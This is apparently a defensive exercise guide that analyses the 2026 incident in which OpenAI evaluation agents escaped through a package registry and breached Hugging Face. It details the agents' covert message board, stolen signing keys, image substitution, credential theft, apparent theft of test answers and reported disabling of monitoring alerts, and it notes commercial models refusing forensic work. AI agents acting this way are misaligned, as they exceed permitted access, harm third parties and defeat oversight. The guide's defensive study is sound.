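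The operator can fix this weakness by using a firewall that the registry can't change to block every destination except the approved sources. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule, which prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached service for specific workflows.

### The warnings before the outage

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Responders correctly traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the registry both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.

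OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. Perhaps the staff thought that scanning for weaknesses was normal in a hacking evaluation. That would be an easy mistake to make, because the agents had permission to attack the software in their tasks, though not OpenAI's research network.

The responders probably didn't know that agents had become administrators of the registry the evening before, through a previously unknown flaw in how it renewed access tokens. The first confirmed case of agents running their own code on the registry was on 29 June, two days after the alert. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented this, but other runs held the same credential and could have continued, so staff would have had to stop the whole evaluation or cut off its access to the registry.

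OpenAI could possibly have paused only the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Doing so would have lost little information about the models, and OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the July intrusion were among those 198. But nobody had calculated that percentage in June, and agents on other tasks could still have used the board.

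Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the May sighting and the June alert together, as warnings that the company missed or didn't act on, but the difference between them matters for an exercise. More monitoring would not have solved either problem. In May, people saw the problem, but it did not lead to an adequate response. In June, the alert reached the right people, who investigated it and made the wrong decision.

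Knowledge of the message board also didn't spread. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know about it or understand its significance. By then, one team had known about it for over a month, and the June responders had known for eight days. OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame to accept. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says "should have".

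### The rebuild and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used the registry so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, unfamiliar repositories and added plugins that could run commands, which together meant that someone had administrator-level control. OpenAI discovered the compromise because of the crash, and an intruder that put less load on the registry might have kept its access for much longer.

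Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt registry online by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. They preserved the old registry's storage, which gave investigators evidence, and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.

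These measures closed the known route to administrator rights, but the registry could still connect to the internet. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the registry again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. They didn't need the shared credential to write on it, because the rebuilt registry accepted some changes without any credential.

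OpenAI could have set a stricter condition for restarting. Responders needed evidence that an ordinary job could not use the registry to reach outside systems, which a few blocked attempts can't establish. They had evidence only that they had closed the flaw they knew about.

Removing the connection would have been safer. The registry could have served only the packages it already stored, and any job that needed a new one would have failed or waited for approval. This would have delayed some research, but the delay looks small compared with what followed. After the July intrusion, OpenAI went further and removed the registry from the research environment. The fictional service that hosts the hospitals' model would face a harder choice, because the failed jobs would belong to paying customers.

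Rebuilding the registry also did not change the models. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the period when agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the registry. It later found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of that model's training runs. Responders erased the messages, but the model could have learned in training to look for somewhere to leave new ones.

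OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later saw the intrusion as a result of misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers didn't intend. A security engineer rebuilding a server has little reason to think of misalignment, but someone from the training team might have thought of it. An operator that runs agents should consult someone who knows how they were trained before it approves a restart.

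### The substituted container image

The registry also cached container images from outside sources so that machines didn't have to fetch the same image repeatedly. From 9 July, agents exploited a flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-66384, that made the registry store an image from one source under the name of another. They used it to put their own image in the cache under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a related cybersecurity benchmark.

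If OpenAI's systems had then started or restarted a container that used the trusted name, they could have downloaded the agents' image and run it automatically. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had downloaded or run the image.

If jobs request an image by its cryptographic fingerprint instead of its name, the machine rejects a substitute. Operators can detect past substitutions by comparing the fingerprints of cached images with those at the original source. To repair the damage, they have to fix the software and delete the false copy from the registry and every node that downloaded it.

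JFrog has released fixes for the registry flaws. The software developer Simon Willison reported on 28 July that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight flaws credited to OpenAI (Willison 2026). Other companies that run their own copy of Artifactory should check which version they have.

OpenAI doesn't say which records support its finding that nothing ran the image. An operator who wanted to make the same claim would need several:

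- the times at which the false image entered and left the cache
- a log of every download in that period, with the fingerprint of the image sent and the machine that requested it
- a record from every node of the fingerprints of the images it actually ran, including nodes that no longer exist
- a list of any other registries or caches that could have copied the false image

The registry's log isn't enough by itself, because a node can keep a downloaded image and start it again days later without contacting the registry. Agents also regained administrator rights over the registry on 13 July, so they might have been able to alter the log. The operator should copy the log to a separate system that registry administrators can't change. Kubernetes reports the fingerprint of each running container's image, but this record disappears when someone deletes the container, so the operator has to save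 it elsewhere too.

The value of "no evidence" depends on how likely the records were to reveal the event. Suppose the fictional service finds a substituted image and thinks, before checking, that there is a 20% chance that some job ran it. If its records would reveal 95% of such cases and it finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1%. If half the nodes kept no records, and the search would reveal only 50% of cases, the chance falls only to 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%. The service could tell the hospitals that it found no evidence in both cases, but this should reassure them much less in the second. It should also tell them which machines and dates the search covered.

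### How agents regained administrator access

On 13 July, a week after the rebuild, agents used another flaw to steal the registry's signing key. The registry accepts an administrator's token if it carries a valid signature, so anyone with the key can create new administrator tokens. Deleting an intruder's accounts doesn't help as long as the registry still trusts the key.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the theft that week. The earlier agents had left the key material, along with what was needed to use it, in a part of the registry's cache that anyone could read. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found the key material and created an administrator token, which the registry accepted. They did not need a new flaw in the registry or a hidden program that had survived since 13 July.

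Because a stolen key remained valid and readable, one run's success carried over to another run six days later. Staff might have detected the compromise by searching the cache for keys, or by looking for administrator tokens that the registry had no record of issuing. To fix it, staff have to replace the key and delete every copy of the old one. This also invalidates legitimate tokens signed with the old key, so jobs across the cluster may fail until staff issue new ones. The person in charge has to accept that disruption, possibly in the middle of the night.

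Operators should therefore test whether they have evicted an intruder, rather than assume so when the activity stops. Someone who didn't make the repair should present the old credentials, including a token signed with the old key, and confirm that the registry refuses them. That person should then search for leftover keys and tools in everything an ordinary job can read. A functional exercise can rehearse this on a replica. The organisers hide a dummy signing key in the cache, tell staff that an intruder has administrator access, and ask them to evict the intruder. The eviction fails if the dummy key still works afterwards.

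### Containment on 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests linked to the registry's identities. The agents did a great deal of damage before responders began to stop the evaluation.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a node in a Kubernetes cluster | 3 h 56 min |
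| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account in the registry | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the new administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

Responders didn't know at 12:03 which workload had caused the alert, and only later connected it to ExploitGym. But the stolen secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so waiting for certainty put at risk the system staff relied on to understand the incident. The theft also made recovery much more work, because each secret had to be replaced.

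Once responders understood the scale of the problem, they shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts, all in the first hours of 20 July. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym completely, wiped the nodes it knew were compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage. It also required each research workload to run inside a small virtual machine, at first with no outgoing network access.

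Finding every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the affected model family were shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. An operator with a poor inventory of its models could easily declare an incident over while a copy of the model that caused it is still running.

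### The new response rules

OpenAI has since changed the default decision when staff are unsure. For the most severe alerts, an automated system pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

On 19 July, a pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before agents read the secrets. But OpenAI describes the limit as part of its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions, while the July alert came from a conventional security tool. Staff would also have had to know what to pause. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, which should help once staff know which evaluations to suspect. Until then, they may have to pause everything that uses the affected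 service.

It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders established at some point that the activity came from an evaluation, and they might have closed the alert as false for that reason. The rule therefore needs to define a false alarm, and a sensible definition is an alert for activity that never happened or stayed within its permitted targets. By that definition, the port sweep alert was a real alarm, even though staff knew the source of the sweep.

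How much downtime the rule causes depends on how many alerts staff can't resolve in time. Suppose the fictional service gets twenty alerts a month that seem severe but are false, and its staff can rule out sixteen of them within half an hour. If each of the other four leads to a two-hour pause, customers lose eight hours of service a month. That may be acceptable for internal research but not for a model that doctors use on the ward. The service could first cut the registry's outside connections and stop new jobs from starting, and interrupt running jobs only if the alert involves them.

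OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company reached that conclusion after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. A page is also useful only if the people who receive it act on it, as the alert in June showed.

OpenAI's revised incident plan is meant to settle who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It will also define which teams must take part and which behaviour requires escalation, such as an attempt to cross a security boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI hasn't published who holds each of these powers. For an exercise, that matters more than the list of decisions, because players need to know whether the person on call overnight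 can stop a run without a manager's approval.

### Developments since August

An incident on 20 September raises doubts about how well the new rules work. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's allegations, which no court has tested. The state says an agent in a training run escaped its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. It says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that is right, the delay was about four times the limit OpenAI had announced in August, although the limit may not apply to this kind of alert.

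The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the July attack. OpenAI's report supports part of this allegation, since it describes the sighting in May and the decision in June, but it doesn't settle the state's broader claim that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

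According to the same article, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This affects the 30-minute rule, because a time limit that starts with an alert gives no protection if the alert never arrives. Operators can reduce this risk by sending regular test alerts through the system and treating a missing one as an incident.

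In June, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites during training. The company apologised on 28 September and admitted that it should have told the agencies its first findings sooner, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*. It has also paused tool-using training and evaluation of its most capable models until stricter safeguards are ready.

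### Exercise questions from the missed decisions

The fictional service could ask its staff the following questions. The weak answers are invented, but each would repeat or allow a mistake from the OpenAI case.

| Decision | Question for the players | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| What to do with the sighting in May | An engineer sees one customer's job leaving files for another's. Whom does she tell, and who must respond? | "She'd mention it to her team." |
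| Whether to stop the run on 27 June | A job that may attack its own test target is scanning the cluster. Who can let it continue, and on what evidence? | "Those jobs always do that." |
| What to repair on 5 and 6 July | What else could an intruder do through the registry, besides using the flaw you found? | "We've fixed the flaw." |
| When to restart on 7 July | Who approves the restart, and which test result would make them refuse? | "The team that did the repair says it's ready." |
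| What to say about the substituted image | Can you tell the hospitals that nothing ran it? Which nodes and dates do your records cover? | "The registry shows no downloads." |
| When to pause on 19 July | Thirty minutes have passed, and nobody knows which job caused the alert. What do you pause? | "Nothing until we find the job." |
| How to confirm the eviction | You've deleted the intruder's accounts. How do you know that a token made with the stolen key no longer works? | "Nobody has logged in since." |

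The facilitator should give the players only what OpenAI's staff knew at each point, because the right decision on 27 June looks obvious to anyone who knows what happened in July. It also helps to include one alert that turns out to be harmless. Otherwise players can do well by stopping everything at once, and the exercise won't test whether they can tell when to let customers' jobs continue.

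## The cluster compromise at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents from OpenAI's evaluation broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to their own test. They had reached the internet through the package registry that OpenAI had rebuilt days earlier. Starting from a program that processes datasets, they gained control of machines, credentials and parts of several Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face had to detect and stop the agents without knowing whose they were.

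Most of the evidence comes from the two companies. Hugging Face's account had no independent forensic confirmation when noze, a small technology firm, summarised it in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

### From a dataset to other clusters

Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models. Programs called workers open uploaded datasets so that visitors can view and search them. Anyone with an account can upload a dataset, so the workers routinely handle untrusted files. In July, they ran inside a production cluster where they could access production credentials.

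| Stage (UTC) | Cause | Possible warning | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset makes a worker return its own files (11 July, 04:38) | The loader checked which web addresses a dataset could point to, but not local files | Keys or system files in a dataset's preview | Let the loader open only the dataset's own files, and keep secrets off the worker |
| A dataset runs code on a worker (16:07) | The loader treated part of the dataset's settings as code | A worker that starts unfamiliar programs | Treat settings as plain data, and open each dataset in a disposable virtual machine |
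| The agents move from a worker to its node (that evening) | Workers could obtain the node's identity and request further credentials | A privileged container that no engineer deployed | Block access to the node's credentials, and refuse privileged containers |
| The agents reach other clusters (from about 22:43) | One shared credential had far too many rights | A management account that suddenly lists every cluster | Give each cluster its own credential with few rights |

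The agents got their first credentials without running any code, because the worker returned them in its reply. Within half an hour, an agent had posted them on the message board for other runs to use. An alarm that detects only hostile programs would not have gone off during the first eleven and a half hours.

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 workers and gained full control of at least one production node. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

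Some controls worked. One agent used a node's credentials to read that node's record, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

In other places, the agents' behaviour limited the damage more than Hugging Face's defences did. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud services as a simulation, so nothing was changed (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). A saboteur with the same credentials might have deleted data.

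### One credential for many clusters

The most serious weakness was a shared connector, an account that a management tool uses to reach many clusters. According to noze, a setup error had put this account in the Kubernetes group whose members have unrestricted rights. The agents found the account's credential among the secrets a compromised worker could read.

OpenAI says the credential let an agent list about 54 clusters, but it confirms administrator-equivalent access to only one connected cluster and new containers in two. Both noze and the security vendor HiddenLayer describe administrator access across several clusters. The accounts may differ because noze describes what the credential allowed, while OpenAI describes what it could confirm its agents did. A red team should report both what a credential allowed and what the intruder is confirmed to have done, because the next intruder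 may use rights that this one did not.

A shared credential opens every cluster, and if each cluster stores a copy, an intruder can steal it from any of them. Suppose the fictional service runs 20 clusters, and each has an independent 2% chance per year that an intruder reads its secrets. With a separate credential for each cluster, the service loses an average of 0.4 clusters a year. With one shared administrator credential, the chance that someone steals it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the thief gets all 20 clusters. The average loss rises to about 6.7 clusters a year, nearly 17 times as many.

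This also undermines the most expensive way to separate tenants. If the service gave the hospitals their own cluster but managed it through the shared connector, an intruder in any other customer's cluster could still reach the hospitals' letters.

The damage extended beyond the clusters, so a map of the blast radius that showed only clusters would have been incomplete. The stored secrets also included credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, messaging platform and virtual private network (VPN), which connects staff and machines to the company's internal systems. The agents used a VPN key to join an outside machine to that network, on which noze counts 181 devices.

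### Detection over a weekend

The intrusion began on a Saturday, and by noze's daily counts, about two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed took place that weekend. The last action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access and almost 58 hours after a worker first leaked its files.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts and that found the compromise by connecting several signals. But accounts of the company's later timeline disagree about how well this worked during the attack. noze writes that several tools produced signals but nothing combined them in time. TryHackMe's *The Agent That Went Rogue*, a training exercise based on the case, describes a system that did combine the signals but didn't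 raise the alert's severity or contact the on-call team.

Hugging Face needed better detection if its system never connected the signals, or a different paging rule if the system connected them but paged no one. The company says it has improved both detection and alerting, and that a high-severity signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that weekend paging was at least part of the problem.

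Hugging Face's notice doesn't give the time of the first useful alert. Paging someone by phone could have saved most of two days if the alert came on Saturday afternoon, but would have saved very little if it came on Monday morning.

Elastic, which sells security software, has matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules it already offers. An operator can use this list to check its own monitoring for gaps. But Hugging Face's tools had produced signals too, so an operator also needs to test whether an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday reaches someone who can disconnect a worker.

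### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of the company's timeline. The 17,600 recovered actions run from 9 to 13 July, and investigators sorted them into about 6,280 groups. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved logs of many of these actions from the outside machine that the agents used as a base, so the total includes about 4,900 actions from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face. Most of the actions led nowhere, so the total is a poor measure of damage, though it is a good measure of how much evidence the defenders had to sort.

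Hugging Face used AI for this work, which it says took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face less restricted access to its models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

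Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, but says this isn't an argument against safety filters on commercial models. The advice is sensible for a company with spare GPUs. A smaller operator might do better to arrange special access with a commercial provider in advance, though it would then have to send another company its attack logs, which might contain live credentials. Either way, staff should try the model on old attack logs first. If they run their own model, they also need GPUs outside the compromised cluster, because otherwise the intruder might be able to read the investigation.

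The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the encoding. If the fictional service replaced only the 25 credentials found in its first search, another 75 stolen ones might still work. It would be safer to replace every credential that a compromised machine could read, whether or not the logs show a theft.

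Staff can practise this kind of analysis in TryHackMe's exercise, which uses 279 invented events to represent the 17,600 real ones. TryHackMe warns that the exercise's neatly aligned logs make the task easier than it would be in a real company.

### Recovery and the software supply chain

Hugging Face says it closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the intruder from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened its admission controls, the rules for which containers a cluster accepts. The company hired outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

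The order of such repairs matters. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. Closing paths one by one may give an intruder time to open new ones. It is usually better to disconnect the affected machines from the network before replacing their credentials, even though this interrupts service to customers.

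As at OpenAI, the agents had also used a stolen signing key to create valid tokens, so Hugging Face had to replace more than the credentials it knew about. The agents also had working tokens for the company's messaging platform, so responders who discussed their plans there risked revealing them to the agents. OpenAI reports that its agents accessed the platform, but not that they followed the response on it. Responders should agree on a separate channel before an incident, since they can't safely arrange one over a channel they no longer trust.

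Hugging Face had to check its software supply chain separately, because other companies download its packages and container images. On 13 July, the agents changed a private source repository and proposed a code change, which started an automated job. Nobody merged or released the change. Three days later, Hugging Face announced that it had verified its images and published packages as clean. noze reports that published items matched their expected cryptographic fingerprints, and that investigators found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to the automated jobs. The second finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a modified repository, unless it describes what remained after the agents' branch was deleted.

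A company needs both checks, because matching fingerprints can't rule out harmful code added before the build. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a clean result also doesn't mean the intruder was unable to make changes.

Hugging Face's assessment of customer data also became more precise. On 16 July, the company was still determining whether the agents had accessed any. By 27 July, it had concluded that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the evaluation, along with records of searches on the dataset server. An operator in the same position may not know until the fourteenth day what customer data was accessed, so it can't make promises to customers about this on the third day.

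### How the two investigations became one

Hugging Face's first notice didn't name an attacker. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. Neither company appears to have known then that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's registry led its staff to investigate. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible by trying to warn Hugging Face (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

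The match alone was strong evidence but not proof. The agents had also collected Hugging Face users' credentials from public web pages, where two unrelated attackers could easily find the same one. But Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the outside storage account and seen the network name of OpenAI's registry, which made coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

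The companies might have found it sooner. Hugging Face hadn't publicly shared the technical signs of the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*. If the company had found the registry's name by 17 July and told OpenAI that day, OpenAI could have started its investigation two days before agents took over a node in OpenAI's own cluster. It's unclear from OpenAI's report when Hugging Face found the name, so this may not have been possible.

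Companies can compare stolen credentials by exchanging cryptographic fingerprints instead of the credentials themselves. This is safe for long, random tokens but not for short passwords, which someone could guess and check against the fingerprints. The comparison would take minutes, but finding the right person at the other company could take days.

The first public accounts seemed to describe different attacks. The Record noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. According to OpenAI's later report, both were part of the same attack, in which the agents used exposed user accounts together with flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing. Investigators comparing two incidents shouldn't rule out a connection just because each victim saw a different part of the attack.

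### Modal and its exposed customer

The outside machine that the agents used as a base ran on Modal, a company that rents out computing. One of Modal's customers had built a service for running code and left it open to the internet without a login, and the agents gained full control inside that customer's container. The weakness was in the customer's application, although early news reports described this as access to Modal's systems.

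Modal says its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". Hugging Face amended its account to make this clear, and OpenAI's description is consistent with it. There is no sign that the agents reached Modal's other customers. OpenAI describes the agents using the container to relay traffic and store results, and doesn't report an attempt to break out of it. So the case is weak evidence of how well Modal's isolation would withstand an attack.

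If the platform's isolation fails, the provider has to repair it and consider warning every tenant. If one tenant leaves an application open, that tenant has to add a login and replace its credentials, while the provider may only need to suspend the application and preserve its logs. The fictional service should expect calls about both problems, including one from a stranger who says that a machine at the service is attacking them, and its staff won't know at first which problem they are dealing with.

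### Whether the weaknesses of 2024 recurred

One of the weaknesses that Wiz reported in 2024 seems to have recurred in a similar form. Wiz had uploaded a model that obtained its node's credentials from Amazon's metadata service. In July 2026, the agents used the same service to obtain node credentials from the dataset workers. noze reports that Hugging Face blocked containers' access to the service across the whole cluster only after the intrusion.

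This doesn't show that Hugging Face ignored the earlier warning. The company had reported those issues as resolved, and Wiz had tested the service that runs models, not the dataset workers. Hugging Face may have protected one cluster and missed another, or a later change may have undone the fix.

The other similarities are weaker. In both years, content from a user's account led to code running on Hugging Face's machines. But in 2024 Hugging Face knowingly allowed model files that could contain code, while the dataset flaws in 2026 were mistakes in a loader. Wiz also found in 2024 that it could overwrite other customers' container images, and nothing reported about July 2026 suggests that the agents could do this.

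noze is critical of Hugging Face's preparation. It argues that the intrusion became serious because of three ordinary mistakes: the connector's excessive rights, a signing key stored where a compromised program could read it, and a valid VPN key in the same position. Hugging Face acknowledges that the weaknesses were ordinary but emphasizes the speed of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes its conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

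The speed of the attack and the company's own security errors may both have contributed to the compromise. Suppose one attempt in 5,000 finds a way through, and the attempts are independent. A person who makes 200 attempts in a weekend has about a 4% chance of success. An agent that makes 12,000 has about a 91% chance. A company could have had such a weakness for years and avoided a breach by luck. The speed of the attack might help excuse slow forensics, but it doesn't explain why the connector had unrestricted rights. An engineer could have found that error by listing the members of one Kubernetes group.

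### Questions for an exercise

The fictional service could put these questions to its staff, with a weekend start:

- At 5 a.m. on Saturday, a dataset preview contains what looks like a production key. Who gets the call, and can that person stop all dataset processing without asking a manager?
- An intruder controls one worker. Which clusters, cloud accounts and private networks can its credentials open? Staff should answer from a list they can produce within the hour, not from memory.
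- The intruder has a token for the company chat. Where does the response team talk now, and how does each member learn about the change?
- The commercial model refuses to read the attack logs. Which model do staff use instead, on whose GPUs, and when did they last test it?
- The first log search finds 25 stolen credentials. Do staff replace those 25, or everything the compromised machines could read? How long would the second option keep the hospitals' model offline?
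- The hospitals ask whether the software they downloaded on Sunday is safe. What have staff checked besides the fingerprints of the published packages?
- Another company calls about an apparently unrelated incident and has found some of the service's credentials. Who may compare evidence with it, and what can they share before the lawyers arrive on Monday?

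## Writing a red-team scope for shared AI infrastructure

A red-team scope is the written agreement on what the team may attack, from what starting point and within what limits. The fictional service that hosts the hospitals' model needs one before anyone tests its clusters, because thirty other customers depend on the same systems and none of them has agreed to take part. Its managers first have to decide which attacks are worth simulating and whose permission they need.

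### Choosing scenarios by evidence

Some of the best-documented attacks on AI clusters are simple. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across many machines. It doesn't require authentication, because its developers expect users to run it on an isolated network. Anyone who leaves a Ray cluster open to the internet therefore lets strangers use its GPUs.

Criminals have done this on a large scale in two campaigns, known as ShadowRay. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first from September 2023 to March 2024, and researchers at the security firm Oligo detected the second in early November 2025. The missing authentication has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and was still unpatched at that time because the developers considered it a design decision.

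The attackers mostly mine cryptocurrency. Wiz reports that they limit the miners to about 60% of a machine's capacity, so that nobody notices a slowdown, and hide the GPU use from Ray's metrics. They have also stolen cloud tokens, models and datasets, and used captured clusters to attack more Ray servers. An operator can look for miners by measuring GPU load on the host and comparing it with Ray's metrics. The operator has to close the cluster to the internet and replace every credential the cluster held to fix the exposure.

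In the latest counts, from November 2025, Oligo Security found over 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, while eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes the firm as saying more than 230,000. Oligo compares this with "thousands" at the time of its first research, yet a caption in the same post calls the growth tenfold, which would imply a starting figure of about 20,000. The firm has confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, and some are honeypots, decoys researchers use to attract attackers. Exposure is common, but the figures don't measure how many clusters criminals have hijacked.

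The service could have the same problem even if it isn't exposed to the internet. Ray relies on an isolated network, so if one customer runs it and no working network policy separates the tenants, every other customer may already be inside that network.

| Scenario | Evidence | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Management software open to the internet | Two criminal campaigns | A weekly scan of the service's own addresses |
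| A credential with excessive rights | Agents used one to spread between Hugging Face's clusters in July 2026 | Cluster objective |
| An altered image in the registry | Wiz found it possible at Hugging Face in 2024; agents substituted an image at OpenAI in 2026 | Registry objective |
| A container escape on a GPU node | Three flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit in about a year | Node objective, on machines without customers |
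| Bit flips in GPU memory | Laboratory results | Discussion only |

The red team should work on questions that a scan can't settle, such as what an intruder could do with an engineer's credential. ShadowRay has the strongest record of real attacks, but a scan can find an open management page in an afternoon, so three weeks of a red team's time on ShadowRay would be wasted.

### Who can authorise a test

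A service's senior management can authorise an attack on machines the service owns, but if it rents them, it also has to follow the owner's rules. The large cloud providers let customers test their own resources, but their rules differ for the shared systems underneath. Under the European Union's rules for banks, a test can include a shared provider.

| Rules | Approval | Shared systems |
|---|---|---|
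| AWS | None for penetration tests of one's own account; a request form for red-team events | Customers may not test AWS's infrastructure or services |
| Google Cloud | None | Tests may affect only the customer's own projects |
| Microsoft Azure | None since June 2017 | Testers may try to escape some shared containers, but must stop and report if they succeed |
| EU financial sector | The institution's management and a public authority approve the scope | The test can include a provider, which then has to take part |

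A company that rents from AWS may run an ordinary penetration test without asking for approval, so it could easily miss the request form for network stress tests above AWS's limits. It has to apply for those at least 14 business days ahead. Google requires no notice and asks testers to report flaws through its reward programme, according to its *Cloud Security FAQ*. Microsoft dropped pre-approval for Azure in 2017, but testers must still follow its rules.

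Those rules are the most useful model of the three for the service. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* encourages researchers to create a small number of trial tenants and use them to prove that one tenant can read another's data. Researchers may not access data that isn't wholly their own. Microsoft also keeps its automated defences running during tests and reserves the right to respond to anything that looks malicious.

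Microsoft's instruction to stop after an escape protects its other customers, but it also prevents outside testers from learning how far an intruder could have gone. Only the provider can authorise testing beyond that point, so a customer who wants to know has to persuade the provider to run such a test or take part in one.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives financial institutions a legal route to including outside technology providers in a red-team test. It requires the institutions that authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. This is a red-team test run on live production systems and based on intelligence about likely attackers. An institution that includes a provider in the scope must make sure that the provider takes part, and the institution remains responsible for compliance.

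Suppose the bigger client that the service hopes to win is a bank with this duty. A test on live systems could disturb the hospitals, which aren't financial institutions and have no say in the bank's plans. Under DORA, if a provider's participation would probably harm its service to customers the law doesn't cover, or the confidentiality of their data, the parties can agree in writing to a pooled test. The provider then hires an external tester directly, and one designated institution directs a single test for several institutions.

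Pooling also saves time. If five banks used the service and each tested it separately for 12 weeks every three years, a red team would be testing it for 60 of every 156 weeks, about 38% of the time. One pooled test would take 12 weeks, about 8% of the time.

A pooled test involves several financial institutions, so a service with only one bank among its customers can't use this route. A pooled test also doesn't give the hospitals a vote. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires those managing a test to consider its effects on third parties, but doesn't require anyone to consult them. The service should state in all its customer contracts that it tests live systems with dummy accounts and that testers may not open customers' data. It shouldn't give customers the dates, because one might mention them to the engineers whose reactions the test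 is meant to measure.

### What frameworks ask of AI developers

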